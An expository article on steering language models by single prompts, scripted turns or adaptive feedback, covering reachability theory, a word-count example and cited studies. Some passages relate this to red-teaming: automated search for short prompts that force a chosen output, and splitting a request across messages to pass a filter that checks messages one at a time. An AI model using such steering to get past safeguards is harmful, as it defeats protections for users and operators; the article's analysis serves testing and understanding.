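# Closed-loop multi-turn steering of language models compared with single-prompt control

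## What are open-loop and closed-loop control of a language model?

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People usually steer its output by choosing what they send. They can send one message and take the reply, send a series of messages written beforehand, or read each reply before deciding on the next message. The last method is feedback control, which a thermostat also uses to keep a room at a set temperature. It may produce outputs that no single message would, or it may only produce the same outputs more often and in fewer attempts. Which of these is true matters to people who build software on language models and to those who do red-teaming, the deliberate testing of a model for unwanted behaviour before or after release. If conversations can produce outputs that single messages cannot, testers who send only single messages will miss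 those outputs however many they send.

Control is open-loop when the controller sets every input before observing any output. A toaster on a timer, for example, heats for two minutes however brown the bread gets. In closed-loop control, also called feedback control, the controller chooses each input after observing earlier outputs. Norbert Wiener made feedback central to cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, in 1948, as Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues recount in *When control meets large language models* (2026). Their survey classes the search for a good prompt as an "open-loop feed-forward control mechanism", since the prompt goes in at the start and no correction follows.

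The target model is the language model that someone wants to steer, and the controller is the person or program that chooses the messages sent to it. The judge is the person, program or other model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. The budget is the number of messages, conversations or model calls that the controller may use.

### Conversation as a control system

Treating a conversation as a control system requires defining its state, inputs, dynamics and readout. The state is all the text in the target model's context when it starts the next reply. The input is the user's next message. The dynamics are the model together with its sampling rule, the procedure that picks each token from the probabilities the model computes. One common rule always picks the most probable token; others draw at random, so the same message can produce different replies. The readout converts the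 reply into the quantity being controlled, such as a word count or a formality score.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, give this picture an exact form, which they call a dialogue process. It is a control system with random outcomes that moves in discrete steps, and six things define it: (φ, 𝒯, 𝒳, 𝒰, h, 𝒴). Here 𝒯 numbers the turns, 𝒳 is the set of possible texts, 𝒰 the set of permitted inputs and 𝒴 the set of possible measurements. The process then runs as follows, for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

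- x₀ = the initial prompt
- xₜ = φ(xₜ₋₁, …, x₀; uₜ₋₁, …, u₀)
- yₜ = h(xₜ)

A conversation starts from some text x₀. The reply at turn t depends on x₀, all earlier replies and every input the controller has sent so far. The map φ, which produces the reply, includes the sampling rule. The readout h takes only the latest reply and returns a measurement. To measure length, for example, h can be a one-line Python function that counts characters.

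In this notation, the "state" xₜ is only the latest reply, and the rest of the history enters as further arguments of φ. In control theory, a state usually contains everything about the past that affects the future, so it is simpler to call the whole transcript the state, which does not change the process. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, had earlier defined the state as the context window, a fixed number of the most recent tokens that drops the oldest as new ones arrive. Their equations treat sampling as noise, and the user supplies the input on alternate turns, so that "the human plays the role of the controller". Nosrati and colleagues let the state grow token by token and let the controller override any token. The message is a better unit for ordinary conversation, because a user does not normally intervene halfway through a sentence.

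The definition does not specify how the inputs are chosen, which is where open-loop and closed-loop control differ. Cheng and colleagues set aside controller design and ask what inputs could achieve at all, which is the formal question of reachability. Under open-loop control, the controller fixes the messages u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on before the conversation begins. Under closed-loop control, it computes each message from the transcript so far, uₜ = π(x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, xₜ), where π is a policy, a rule that assigns a next message to every possible transcript. The target model and φ are the same in both cases.

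### A summary of exactly 100 words

Suppose a user wants a summary of exactly 100 words, and the first reply is equally likely to have 130 words or 90. If the user's second message, prepared in advance, is "cut 20 words", the result has 110 words or 70. The average first reply has 110 words, so the user might instead prepare "cut 10 words". This removes the average error but still misses the target in both cases, at 120 words or 80. A fixed change in length can be right in only one of the two cases. For example, "cut 30 words" gives 100 words or 60, so it succeeds half the time.

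A closed-loop controller counts the words in the first reply before sending a correction, so the correction doesn't depend on a guess about length. It sends "cut 30" after a reply of 130 words and "add 10" after a reply of 90. If the model complies, the second draft has 100 words in both cases.

The adaptive controller's advantage in this example depends on two conditions. First, the length of the first reply varies by chance. If it were always 130 words, the user could write "cut 30" in advance, and counting would gain nothing. Second, the script can only request changes of fixed amounts. Without that restriction, it could include the message "rewrite this in exactly 100 words", which leaves the counting to the target model. If the model counted reliably, this script would do as well as the adaptive controller. Feedback helps here only because the controller counts words, which the model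 does not do reliably itself.

Then there is the condition "if the model complies". Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested it on 19 models in almost exactly this task. (They give the name "controller" to the model that revises the text, which is the target model in the terms used above.) A program counts the words of each draft and reports the current length, the required length, the number of words to add or delete, and any required phrase that has gone missing. The model gets up to eight revisions, and the loop stops at the first draft that meets every requirement. If d is the error in words and a is the change that the model actually makes, then

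dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + aₜ

and a perfect correction has aₜ = −dₜ. In the example the error is +30 or −10, and the right changes are −30 and +10.

A closed loop can approach its target even when the model makes imperfect corrections. Suppose the target is 100 words and the model makes only two thirds of each requested change. A draft of 130 words would go to 110, then to about 103, then to about 101, because the controller bases each request on a new word count. A model that makes a fixed fraction k of the requested change multiplies the error by 1 − k at each revision, so the error shrinks for any k between 0 and 2. This tolerance of imprecise execution is the classic argument for feedback, and a script lacks it.

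Real models do not consistently make a fixed fraction of the requested change. Jiang and colleagues held drafts constant, varied the requested change, and recorded what each model did. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked for deletions and add too little when asked for additions. For tested requests between 10 deletions and 20 additions, the median change by Qwen3 30B-A3B was zero, so asking it to add 10 words would typically leave the 90-word summary at 90 words each turn. In the full task, success within eight revisions ranged from 1.5% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so perfect measurement was not enough for the controller to steer the weaker models. Larger models did not always do better, as Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.4% and the much larger Qwen3 32B only 30.0%. In 84.8% of failed runs, the model exactly repeated an earlier draft.

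### Having turns and having feedback

Conversation and feedback are separate properties, but they are easy to confuse because a person who chats with a model usually has both. Conversation concerns what the target model has in its context when it replies, and feedback concerns what the controller has read when it writes. Five common designs combine them differently.

| Design | The summary task as an example | Does the context accumulate? | Does the next input depend on replies? |
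|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Ask once for 100 words in a fresh conversation and judge the one reply | No | No, there is no next input |
| Resampling | Send the same request in several fresh conversations and keep any reply of 100 words | No | No, though the decision to keep a reply does |
| Iterative prompt refinement | After a reply of 130 words, open a fresh conversation and ask for 80 | No | Yes |
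| Scripted conversation | Ask for a summary, then send "cut 20 words", with both messages written in advance | Yes | No |
| Adaptive conversation | Ask for a summary, count the words, then send "cut 30" or "add 10" | Yes | Yes |

Iterative prompt refinement is closed-loop but single-turn, because the controller learns from each failure while the target model starts each attempt without the earlier ones in its context. In a scripted multi-turn conversation, the model has the whole exchange in its context, but the control is open-loop because the controller doesn't adapt its messages to the model's replies. A study that finds adaptive conversations more successful than single prompts has therefore changed both the feedback to the controller and the number of turns, and the result alone doesn't show which change mattered.

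Some loops fall between the rows, because a controller can paste the latest draft into a new conversation and leave out everything older. Jiang and colleagues used this to vary the context while holding the feedback constant. They took revisions in which a model had begun to repeat itself and continued each one both with the whole earlier exchange in the context and with only the task, the current draft and the current report. Removing the history made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to break out of the repetition at the next step, by 42.2 percentage points, and GLM-4 9B by 49.2 points. Final success rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7% for Llama and by 5.0 points to 8.3% for GLM. On other tasks, with three other model families, removing the history changed the rate of breaking out by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. These runs had already got stuck, so the figures can't be applied to an average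 conversation, but they do show that accumulated context can help or harm even when the feedback is identical.

### The turn effect and the feedback effect

To put a number on each property one needs a common measure. Let G be the set of replies that the judge accepts. All controllers start from the same text and may choose from the same permitted messages, and only the final reply counts. Then:

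- V1 is the highest probability that the reply to a single prompt falls in G, over all permitted prompts.
- VS(T) is the highest probability that the final reply falls in G, over all scripts of at most T messages.
- VA(T) is the highest probability that the final reply falls in G, over all adaptive policies that send at most T messages.

It follows, without any facts about language models, that V1 ≤ VS(T) ≤ VA(T). A single prompt is a script with one message, so the best script cannot do worse than the best single prompt. A script is an adaptive policy that sends the same messages whatever the replies are, so the best adaptive policy cannot do worse than the best script. When the second inequality is strict, the reason is that, as in the summary example, a script's author has to pick the message that is best on average over all possible replies, while an adaptive controller can pick the best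 message for the reply it received. Picking the best message for each reply never gives a lower average than sending the best fixed message.

The turn effect is VS(T) − V1, and the feedback effect is VA(T) − VS(T). Their sum is the total advantage of the best adaptive conversation over the best single prompt.

The summary example gives figures for both effects. Suppose the controller can only ask for the summary and then for fixed additions or cuts, and the model carries out each edit exactly with probability c and otherwise leaves the text unchanged. A single prompt never yields 100 words, so V1 = 0. The best two-message script has to guess which case it faces, so VS(2) = c/2, while the adaptive controller has VA(2) = c. The turn effect and the feedback effect are therefore both c/2. A third message makes the feedback effect larger than the turn effect, because the adaptive controller can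 repeat a request that the model did not carry out and stop once the count is right. With c = 0.8, the adaptive controller's chance of success rises from 0.8 to 0.96. The best script's chance stays at 0.4, because another edit sent without checking the draft can spoil a correct draft as easily as it can repair a wrong one.

An adaptive controller can end the conversation as soon as a good reply appears. A script runs to a fixed length, so a good reply partway through doesn't count if the last reply fails. Some of the feedback effect may therefore come from stopping at the right time rather than from better messages.

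Iterative prompt refinement has no place of its own in the ordering because each of its prompts goes to a model with an empty context. Whatever the controller has learned, the chance that the next reply succeeds cannot exceed V1. Refinement does help the controller find the prompt that achieves V1, and it allows several attempts.

All this holds for the best possible controllers, which nobody has, because finding the best script would require knowing how the target model responds to every sequence of messages. Experiments compare the controllers people have managed to build, and either kind may perform better. A well-written single prompt may beat a poorly designed conversation. Extra turns may also fill the context with failed drafts that make the model more likely to produce similar ones. The best policy would avoid this by stopping after one message, but a real controller may fail to stop.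 The permitted messages may also differ between the arms of an experiment. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that for two of three models, one prompt with five worked examples gave wider control over formality than five turns of feedback without examples.

A large measured gap can also be weak evidence about the effect of feedback itself. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) built a program that computes a passage's reading level and asks a model for small edits until the level falls within a set band. The program keeps an edit only if it preserves enough of the names, numbers and keywords in the source and moves the text closer to the band. Depending on the model, the loop reached the band in 92.5 to 98.8% of runs, against 21.1 to 31.6% for what the paper calls single-shot prompting.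 This is a strong result for an engineer who needs text within the band, but a flawed estimate of the effect of feedback. The single-shot runs wrote a passage from a bare topic, while the loop began with an existing passage. The program also used the same formula to guide the edits and to judge success. The single-shot runs averaged about two calls per passage, because the system generated again whenever the length was off. Most importantly, the study compared only single-shot prompting and the full loop, so it cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of repeated editing. That would require a third arm with the same starting passages and the same number of edit requests, all written before anyone had looked at a score.

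## Can a conversation reach an output that no single prompt can?

If a language model always gives the same reply to the same context, reading its replies does not help a controller reach new outputs. Someone could send the messages from a successful conversation again as a fixed script, and the model would repeat its replies. Any advantage over a single prompt would have to come from using multiple turns, and whether that helps depends on what a single message may contain. With tight limits on messages, it is easy to construct cases where a conversation reaches outputs that no single prompt can. Existing controllability theorems do not settle the question when a message can be any text that fits in the context.

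### Replaying a conversation as a script

Suppose the target model is deterministic, so φ gives exactly one reply for each context. The controller follows an adaptive policy π and computes its first message from the starting text x₀ alone, so only one first message, u₀, is possible. The model has one possible reply to it, x₁. The second message, u₁, depends only on x₀, u₀ and x₁, so it is also fixed. The same reasoning applies to every later turn, so the controller can send only one list of messages.

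If we send that list as a script, the first message creates the same context as before, so the model gives the same first reply. The context after the second message is then also the same, and so on to the last reply. The script therefore does as well as the adaptive conversation, so VS(T) ≥ VA(T). Since the best script can never beat the best adaptive policy, the two values are equal and the feedback effect is zero.

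Random choices by the controller don't change this. Each possible set of choices gives one list, and the best list succeeds at least as often as the lists do on average. Stopping early doesn't change it either, because a script can end at the same message.

The result shows that a good script exists, but someone still has to find it, and the obvious way is to hold the adaptive conversation first. The script is also specific to one starting text, so another text may need a different script, while the same adaptive policy can handle both.

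Cheng and colleagues define reachability in a way that already reflects this. Their reachable set after t turns is

R(x₀, 𝒰, t) = { ỹ ∈ 𝒴 : there exist u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ ∈ 𝒰 such that yₜ = ỹ }

An output belongs to the reachable set if some list of inputs produces it, however the controller chose them. This definition is open-loop, although the experiments use feedback. In one sample dialogue, Qwen3-4B had to write a story that was 25.65% formal. Its first attempt scored 12.27%, a message reported that score, and the second attempt scored 25.24%. With a deterministic model, a user could write the message about 12.27% in advance and get the same second story. Most of the experiments used deterministic decoding, so messages written in advance could have produced the same gains over five turns.

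### Why temperature zero does not guarantee a replay

Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. This rule, called greedy decoding, should make the model deterministic, but hosted models often still give different replies to the same request. The underlying reason is that computers round the results of additions, so the order matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

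According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the order of additions varies mainly because the load on the server varies. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server groups the additions. Occasionally the tiny numerical difference changes which token is most probable. The server would produce the same output if it received the same batch again, but no single user controls the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the same explanation. Over longer periods, outputs may also change because a provider may replace the model behind a name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions.

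Running a model on one's own machine removes the other users, but that may not be enough. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes a test on 80 multi-turn tasks with tools, at temperature zero and with one request at a time. Serving software normally saves its intermediate results for the part of a conversation it has already processed and reuses them. Repeated runs matched in every token when this reuse was turned off. When it was on, Qwen2.5-7B produced different outputs from the saved results than from a fresh computation in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision and 82.5% at four-bit precision. A live conversation and its replay can differ in this way. When the experimenters restored the saved state, each method repeated exactly, so the replay result holds if the server's state counts as part of the starting point.

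Operators can also make a model's replies repeatable, though this slows it down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for serving models. In that mode, each request can include a seed, a number that fixes the random draws. The replay result therefore also holds at temperatures above zero, since it requires only that the same inputs give the same reply.

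A small amount of randomness weakens the result only slightly. Suppose an adaptive conversation produces one particular successful transcript in 90% of runs. A fixed script of the controller's messages from that transcript produces it equally often, because both send the same messages as long as the model's replies match the transcript. The script therefore succeeds at least 90% of the time, and feedback can add at most 10 percentage points.

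### Packing the script into one prompt

One message could replace the whole script if it could fill the context with exactly the tokens that come before the last reply. Soatto and colleagues describe a language model as a stateless map, meaning that it has no memory beyond its context. The same context therefore gives the same probabilities for the next reply, however that context came about.

A single user message normally can't give the model the same input as a conversation, because chat systems put markers around each message to show who wrote it. In the summary example, the first draft is between the markers for the model's turn. If the user pastes the whole exchange into a new conversation, all of it, including the draft, is between the markers for the user's turn. Developers train chat models on text with these markers, so a model may respond differently to a draft in its own turn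 than to one the user quotes.

Some controllers can write in the model's role. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) set out a control theory of prompting in which the controller decides at each step whether to add a token or let the model generate one. They note that people who build their own systems can usually do this, but people who use an existing system through its API may not be able to. A controller with this access can put a complete earlier conversation, including its markers, into one request and have the model generate only the last reply.

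Such a request can even do better than the conversation it copies. In a conversation with a fixed number of turns, the chance of success at the last turn depends on how the earlier replies turned out, so the overall success rate is an average over many possible transcripts. A controller that can write the earlier replies can choose the most favourable transcript. (A conversation that stops at the first good reply is a different case, because it gets several chances.)

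For an ordinary user, a pasted transcript is a different input from the original conversation, but some other single prompt may still reach the same output. The best permitted prompt may look nothing like a transcript. For example, the user could supply the draft with the request "this has 130 words, cut 30", and the model might do that just as well as in the original conversation. If the controller already has the exact target text, it can ask the model to repeat it, and any model that copies reliably will produce it. Experiments are needed to find out how much the markers matter for a given model.

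### Limits that can separate the two

The clearest case of a conversation reaching outputs that no single prompt can is when the user's choice of messages is restricted. If a user can pick only from ten prepared messages, and the model is deterministic with a fixed starting text, one message can lead to at most ten different replies, while three messages in a row can lead to as many as 1,000. If any of those replies is not among the first ten, the conversation has reached an output that no single permitted message can. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that the number of reachable outputs can't exceed the number of possible input sequences. With free text, there are so many possible messages that this bound rules out very little.

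A limit on message length can have the same effect. Suppose each message can hold one page, and the user wants an index of the names in a ten-page contract that the model has never seen. The user needs ten messages to send the whole contract.

Bhargava and colleagues prove a related bound for self-attention, the operation through which tokens in a model exchange information. They consider a single self-attention layer that receives a fixed text and k tokens chosen by the controller. Let d be the size of the part of the layer's output that points away from the desired direction when it receives only the fixed text. The desired output is unreachable if, at any position in the fixed text,

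d > kγ

where γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the vectors that represent the controller's tokens. More tokens therefore rule out fewer outputs. The bound covers one layer rather than a whole model, and an output that satisfies it may still be unreachable. It also gives no special advantage to conversations, since one message of 1,000 tokens has the same allowance as ten messages of 100.

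Rules about the form of a message can also prevent a conversation from being packed into a single prompt. If each message must look like something a person would naturally write, a short question may qualify while a pasted transcript does not. A filter that checks messages one at a time can have the same effect. A help desk's software might reject any message with more than one question, so a customer could ask three questions in three messages but not in one. If the software applied its rule to the whole conversation, it would block both.

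Hidden reasoning makes it harder to pack a conversation exactly into one prompt, but it doesn't affect replay. Many models write intermediate reasoning before they reply, and some services hide it from the user. If that reasoning stays in the context for later turns, the user can't copy the full context into a new message. A deterministic model given the same script of user messages would still produce the same reasoning.

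Tools can interfere with both replay and packing. If a model books the last seat on a train during a conversation, replaying the same messages works only if someone resets the booking system first. A conversation can also wait for outside events. A user can ask the model to send an email today and summarise the answer tomorrow, but a single reply that must finish today can't include that summary.

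### Reaching an output with at least a stated probability

Once replies involve chance, "reachable" needs a more careful definition. A model assigns each possible next token a score z, and at a temperature τ above zero the standard sampling rule gives token i the probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The exponential function is never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability at every step, and every finite text has a nonzero probability after every prompt. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1%, has probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. If any nonzero probability counts as reachable, every output is reachable and the question is trivial. Some systems exclude the least probable tokens when sampling, which makes some texts impossible, but which ones depends on the cutoff.

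Soatto and colleagues count an output as θ-reachable if its probability is at least a threshold θ. They call a model controllable if it can reach every meaningful sentence with θ close to 1, or "almost certainly". Because probabilities add up to 1, at most 1/θ different texts can meet the threshold from any one context, and only one can if θ is above one half. To reach many different texts with θ close to 1, a controller therefore needs a different input for each.

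A true separation between conversations and single prompts is then an output whose probability stays below θ for every single prompt and reaches θ for some conversation:

V1 < θ ≤ VA(T)

Which methods reach the target depends on the threshold θ. In the summary example with 80% compliance, both the two-message script (40%) and the adaptive conversation (80%) reach the target if θ is 30%. If θ is 50%, only the adaptive conversation reaches it.

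When replies are random, a conversation that seems to reach a new output may only be producing an old one more often. If a conversation raises the probability of success from 45% to 55%, the output counts as newly reachable at a threshold of 50%, although little has changed in practice. The finding means more if the researcher chose the threshold in advance, and most if the probability is close to 0 for every single prompt and close to 1 for some conversation. Even a low probability may not stop a user who keeps trying, because an output that appears in 1% of replies has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 fresh conversations.

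A separation is harder to prove than to define. Running a conversation many times and counting the successes is enough to show that it reaches an output, but showing that no single prompt does requires ruling out every permitted prompt. Bhargava and colleagues give the Falcon models' vocabulary as 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ different ten-token prompts.

Cheng and colleagues offer a statistical substitute. They choose a distribution of inputs, draw samples from it and sort the measured outputs into N classes. To find every class that has a probability of at least p, with confidence 1 − δ, they need m samples, where

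m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

With ten classes, p = 5% and 95% confidence, 104 samples are enough. However, p is the probability of an output when the inputs are also random. Suppose one prompt in a million always produces the desired output and the others never do. The output's probability is then one in a million, and 104 samples will almost certainly miss it, even though V1 is 1. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees don't carry over to a different choice of inputs.

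The probabilities can also vary from run to run. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical differences between runs had little effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. For a single-token output, a 50% threshold therefore falls in the range where measurements are least stable.

### Are conversational models controllable?

Soatto and colleagues claim that a well-trained conversational model is controllable in the almost-certain sense, so that a user could steer it to any meaning by choosing suitable inputs. They count a sentence as meaningful if it can be assembled from pieces of text found on the internet, and they treat two sentences as having the same meaning if a trained classifier puts them in the same class.

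Their theorems use a simplified conversation in which the model and the user take turns writing one token each. The aim is to set the last ℓ tokens of the context to any desired values. The first theorem states a necessary condition, that for any recent tokens and any desired next token, some choice of the older tokens makes the model produce that next token. The second states a sufficient condition, that the context has a position where, whatever the other tokens are, putting each vocabulary token there in turn produces every possible next token exactly once.

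Real models are very unlikely to meet the second condition. If the token at the chosen position is "big", replacing it with "large" would have to change the next token in every possible context. Some other replacement would have to make the next token "zebra", even in a tax form. Soatto and colleagues postulate that the map from one state to the next is effectively one-to-one between meanings, but they don't argue that this holds for individual tokens. They call the postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and considered the experiments needed to test it infeasible at the time. Their experiments tested whether models can judge complete sentences, not whether users can steer the models.

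Other simplifications limit how far the result applies to real conversations. The equations behind the two theorems leave out sampling noise, so they don't show what happens to the probability of success when replies are random. The controller itself writes half of the tokens it is supposed to steer, whereas a real user has no control over a reply of several hundred tokens once it has started. The analysis also leaves out chain-of-thought reasoning (the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer) and retrieval of outside documents. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the result as a proof of controllability "under strong assumptions", which seems fair.

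Even if the assumptions held, the theorems would not show that feedback adds anything. The proof of the second theorem chooses each input from the current state, as a feedback controller would, but the equations contain no noise, so the controller could calculate every input in advance. The definition of controllability requires only that a suitable sequence of inputs exists. The theorems also don't compare a conversation with a single prompt.

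### How far a single prompt can reach

Bhargava and colleagues define reachability for a single prompt under greedy decoding. Given a fixed text x₀, an output y is reachable if some prompt placed before x₀ makes the model continue with y. The controller is not allowed to write y itself. Unlike Soatto and colleagues, they allow meaningless strings, arguing that a theory restricted to meaningful sentences is hard to apply in practice.

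Since nobody can test every text, they measure controllability on a collection of pairs (x₀, y). A model is k-ε controllable on the collection if

Pr{ y ∉ Rₖ(x₀) } ≤ ε

where Rₖ(x₀) contains the outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can reach. In other words, short prompts fail for no more than a fraction ε of the pairs. This corresponds to V1 for a deterministic model with a limit on length, where each output has a success rate of either 0 or 1.

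"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. An automated search looked for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make the model produce a chosen next token. When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded in over 97% of 5,000 cases. For the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn from the full range of likelihood, the rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Even so, four tokens or fewer were sometimes enough to turn one of the least likely tokens into the most likely one.

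These rates are lower bounds on what a single prompt can reach, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable prompt exists. They also suggest that a study may badly underestimate V1 if it compares conversations with only a few handwritten prompts. The search used feedback to find an input, by trying candidate prompts on the model and keeping the best ones, but the input it found works without further feedback.

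A full reply is much harder to control than one token, because the prompt has to steer hundreds of tokens and the controller can't intervene between them. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs and chatbot conversations to future work, so their high success rates for single tokens don't show that a single prompt can control a whole reply as well as a conversation can.

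## When does reading the replies save tries or raise the odds?

Reading the target model's replies can help in two situations. When the replies vary by chance, a message written in advance may not suit the reply it follows, so reading the replies raises the chance that a conversation succeeds. The second situation is when the model always gives the same replies to the same messages, but the controller doesn't know what they will be. A successful script already exists in that case, as the replay result shows, and reading the replies only reduces the number of tries needed to find it.

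### Random replies

Suppose a language model gives a user a quiz of three statements, one per reply, each equally likely to be true or false. The user may send only "true" or "false" and must answer all three correctly to pass. A user who reads each statement before answering and knows whether it is true will always pass, while one who has to write all three answers beforehand can only guess.

More generally, let each reply be one of k equally likely kinds, whatever came before it, and let each permitted message fit exactly one kind. The conversation succeeds only if the controller's message fits the latest reply T times in a row. Any message in a script has a chance of 1/k of fitting, and because the kinds are independent these chances multiply:

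VS = (1/k) × (1/k) × … × (1/k) = k⁻ᵀ

No choice of messages improves on this, since every message has the same chance at every turn. An adaptive controller that recognises the kind of each reply always succeeds, so VA = 1. In the quiz, k = 2 and T = 3, so the best script has a 1/8 (12.5%) chance of success and the feedback effect is 87.5 percentage points.

Reading the replies can help even if the controller sometimes misreads them. If it recognises each kind with probability 90%, it passes the three-statement quiz 72.9% of the time. With ten statements, it passes 34.9% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the best script.

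There is also a limit on what a given amount of reading can add. Suppose the controller reduces each reply to a label, such as "true" or "false", and M different sequences of labels are possible. For each sequence, an adaptive policy sends one fixed list of messages. The chance that this sequence occurs and the conversation succeeds can't exceed the success rate of that list as a script, which is at most VS. Adding up over all the sequences gives

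VA ≤ M × VS

The quiz has eight possible sequences and reaches this limit exactly. A single yes-or-no reading can therefore at most double the chance of success.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove a related limit in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If X is the state of the system before the controller acts and C is the controller's action, then

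ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a closed-loop controller achieves. The right side contains the largest reduction that any open-loop controller can achieve and the information that the closed-loop controller gathers about X. In their example, a controller can flip a single bit or leave it alone, and the bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. If the controller doesn't read the bit, one bit of uncertainty remains whatever it does. If it reads the bit and flips every 1, the result is always 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty.

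This limit applies to a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the multi-step version "very weak" because it guarantees only that some strategy satisfies it. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a system that always ends in the same wrong state has zero entropy.

### Repeating a script instead of reading

A user who can't read the statements can still take the quiz several times. If one try succeeds with probability p, then n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

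1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Under the resampling formula, a 90% chance of passing the quiz at least once requires (7/8)ⁿ ≤ 0.1, so n ≥ ln 0.1 / ln(7/8) ≈ 17.2. The user therefore needs 18 scripted conversations, which contain 54 answers, while the adaptive user needs only three answers. With ten statements, the same 90% chance takes 2,357 scripted conversations.

Even very crude feedback reduces the number of answers needed for a pass. A user who never sees the statements, but learns at once when an answer is wrong and then starts again, needs 14 answers on average, compared with 24 for a user who always completes the script.

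The formula assumes that the tries are independent and share the same p. With a deterministic model, 100 tries succeed no more often than one. The formula also overestimates the odds when p is an average over requests with different success rates. Suppose half of the requests succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average is 10%, so the formula gives a 65% chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds. The true chance is 45%, because more tries don't help with the requests that never succeed. Tries within one conversation are even less likely to be independent, because the failed drafts stay in the context.

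Resampling also requires reading the replies, because a judge has to pick the best of the n replies, and the judge's errors limit the result. Suppose 12.5% of replies are good, and the judge accepts every good reply but also 5% of the bad ones. If the user keeps the first reply the judge accepts, it will be good only 74% of the time, no matter how many tries are allowed. But resampling doesn't require choosing the next message based on the last reply. This can save work, because checking a finished answer is often easier than working out how to correct an unfinished one.

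### A fixed model that the controller doesn't know

A combination lock shows how feedback can help when nothing is random. A lock with four dials of ten positions each has 10,000 combinations. If the only signal is whether the lock opens, finding the right combination takes up to 10,000 tries, and about 5,000 on average. If each dial clicks at its correct position, a person can set the dials in turn, which takes at most 40 tries, ten per dial, and 22 on average.

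Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used a larger version, a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A blind search takes 50 billion billion tries on average, but about 500 are enough if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting. Simon argued from this example that selectivity in problem solving always comes from "some kind of feedback of information from the environment".

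The clicks don't change which combination opens the lock, and someone who knew it could open either lock on the first try. The reachable set is the same with and without feedback, and only the number of tries the search takes differs. For a language model, the dials could be four choices in writing a prompt, such as its wording, format, order of parts and included example. Each try is then a single prompt in a fresh conversation, and the search is iterative prompt refinement.

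*A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) later made the comparison precise by analysing a combination lock with A choices at each of H steps. Its measure of difficulty equals A when feedback comes at every step, but grows exponentially with H when feedback comes only at the end. In the second case, a lower bound on regret, the total reward that a learner loses compared with someone who knows the combination, also grows exponentially with H, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

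In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) study feedback in words, which can carry more information than a click. The learner must find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options at each step. They measure difficulty as, roughly, the length of the longest series of tries in which each try could still reveal something new about what succeeds. The results are orders of growth without exact constants. The last column applies them to ten options and four steps.

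| Feedback after each try | Order of difficulty | S = 10, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | Sᴸ | 10,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 40 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 4 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

Cutting the number of tries from 10,000 to 40 depends on feedback that shows progress. A click reliably shows that a particular dial is right, but a language model's reply may look equally wrong whether one or three of the four choices were right. Xu and colleagues' measure of difficulty is infinite when the feedback is random text. Simon's count also assumes that the dials can be set independently, so that each one, once set, "does not need to be touched again". Prompt choices may not meet this condition, because a format that works with one example may fail with another.

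The other assumption is that the controller can withdraw a wrong input, as one can turn back a dial. However, a message stays in the context unless the software lets the user edit it. Suppose the four choices are four successive messages and a wrong one spoils the conversation. With a deterministic model, the controller can open a new conversation, resend the messages that worked and test another candidate. This raises the number of messages from 40 to at most 100, because each test of a fourth message requires resending the first three. With random replies, resending the messages may not recreate the same conversation.

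### Inputs that steer and inform

A controller that doesn't know the target model can choose its messages partly for what the replies will reveal. In control theory this is called dual control, a term Alexander Feldbaum introduced in 1960. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026), Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain process has to both direct it towards the goal and probe it to improve later control.

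In the 100-word summary example, one message can both shorten the text and show how the model responds to requests. Suppose the user asks the model to cut 30 words from a 130-word draft, and the new draft has 110 words. The user then knows that the model made only two thirds of the requested cut. If that fraction stays the same, the user can ask for a cut of 15 words and get exactly 100.

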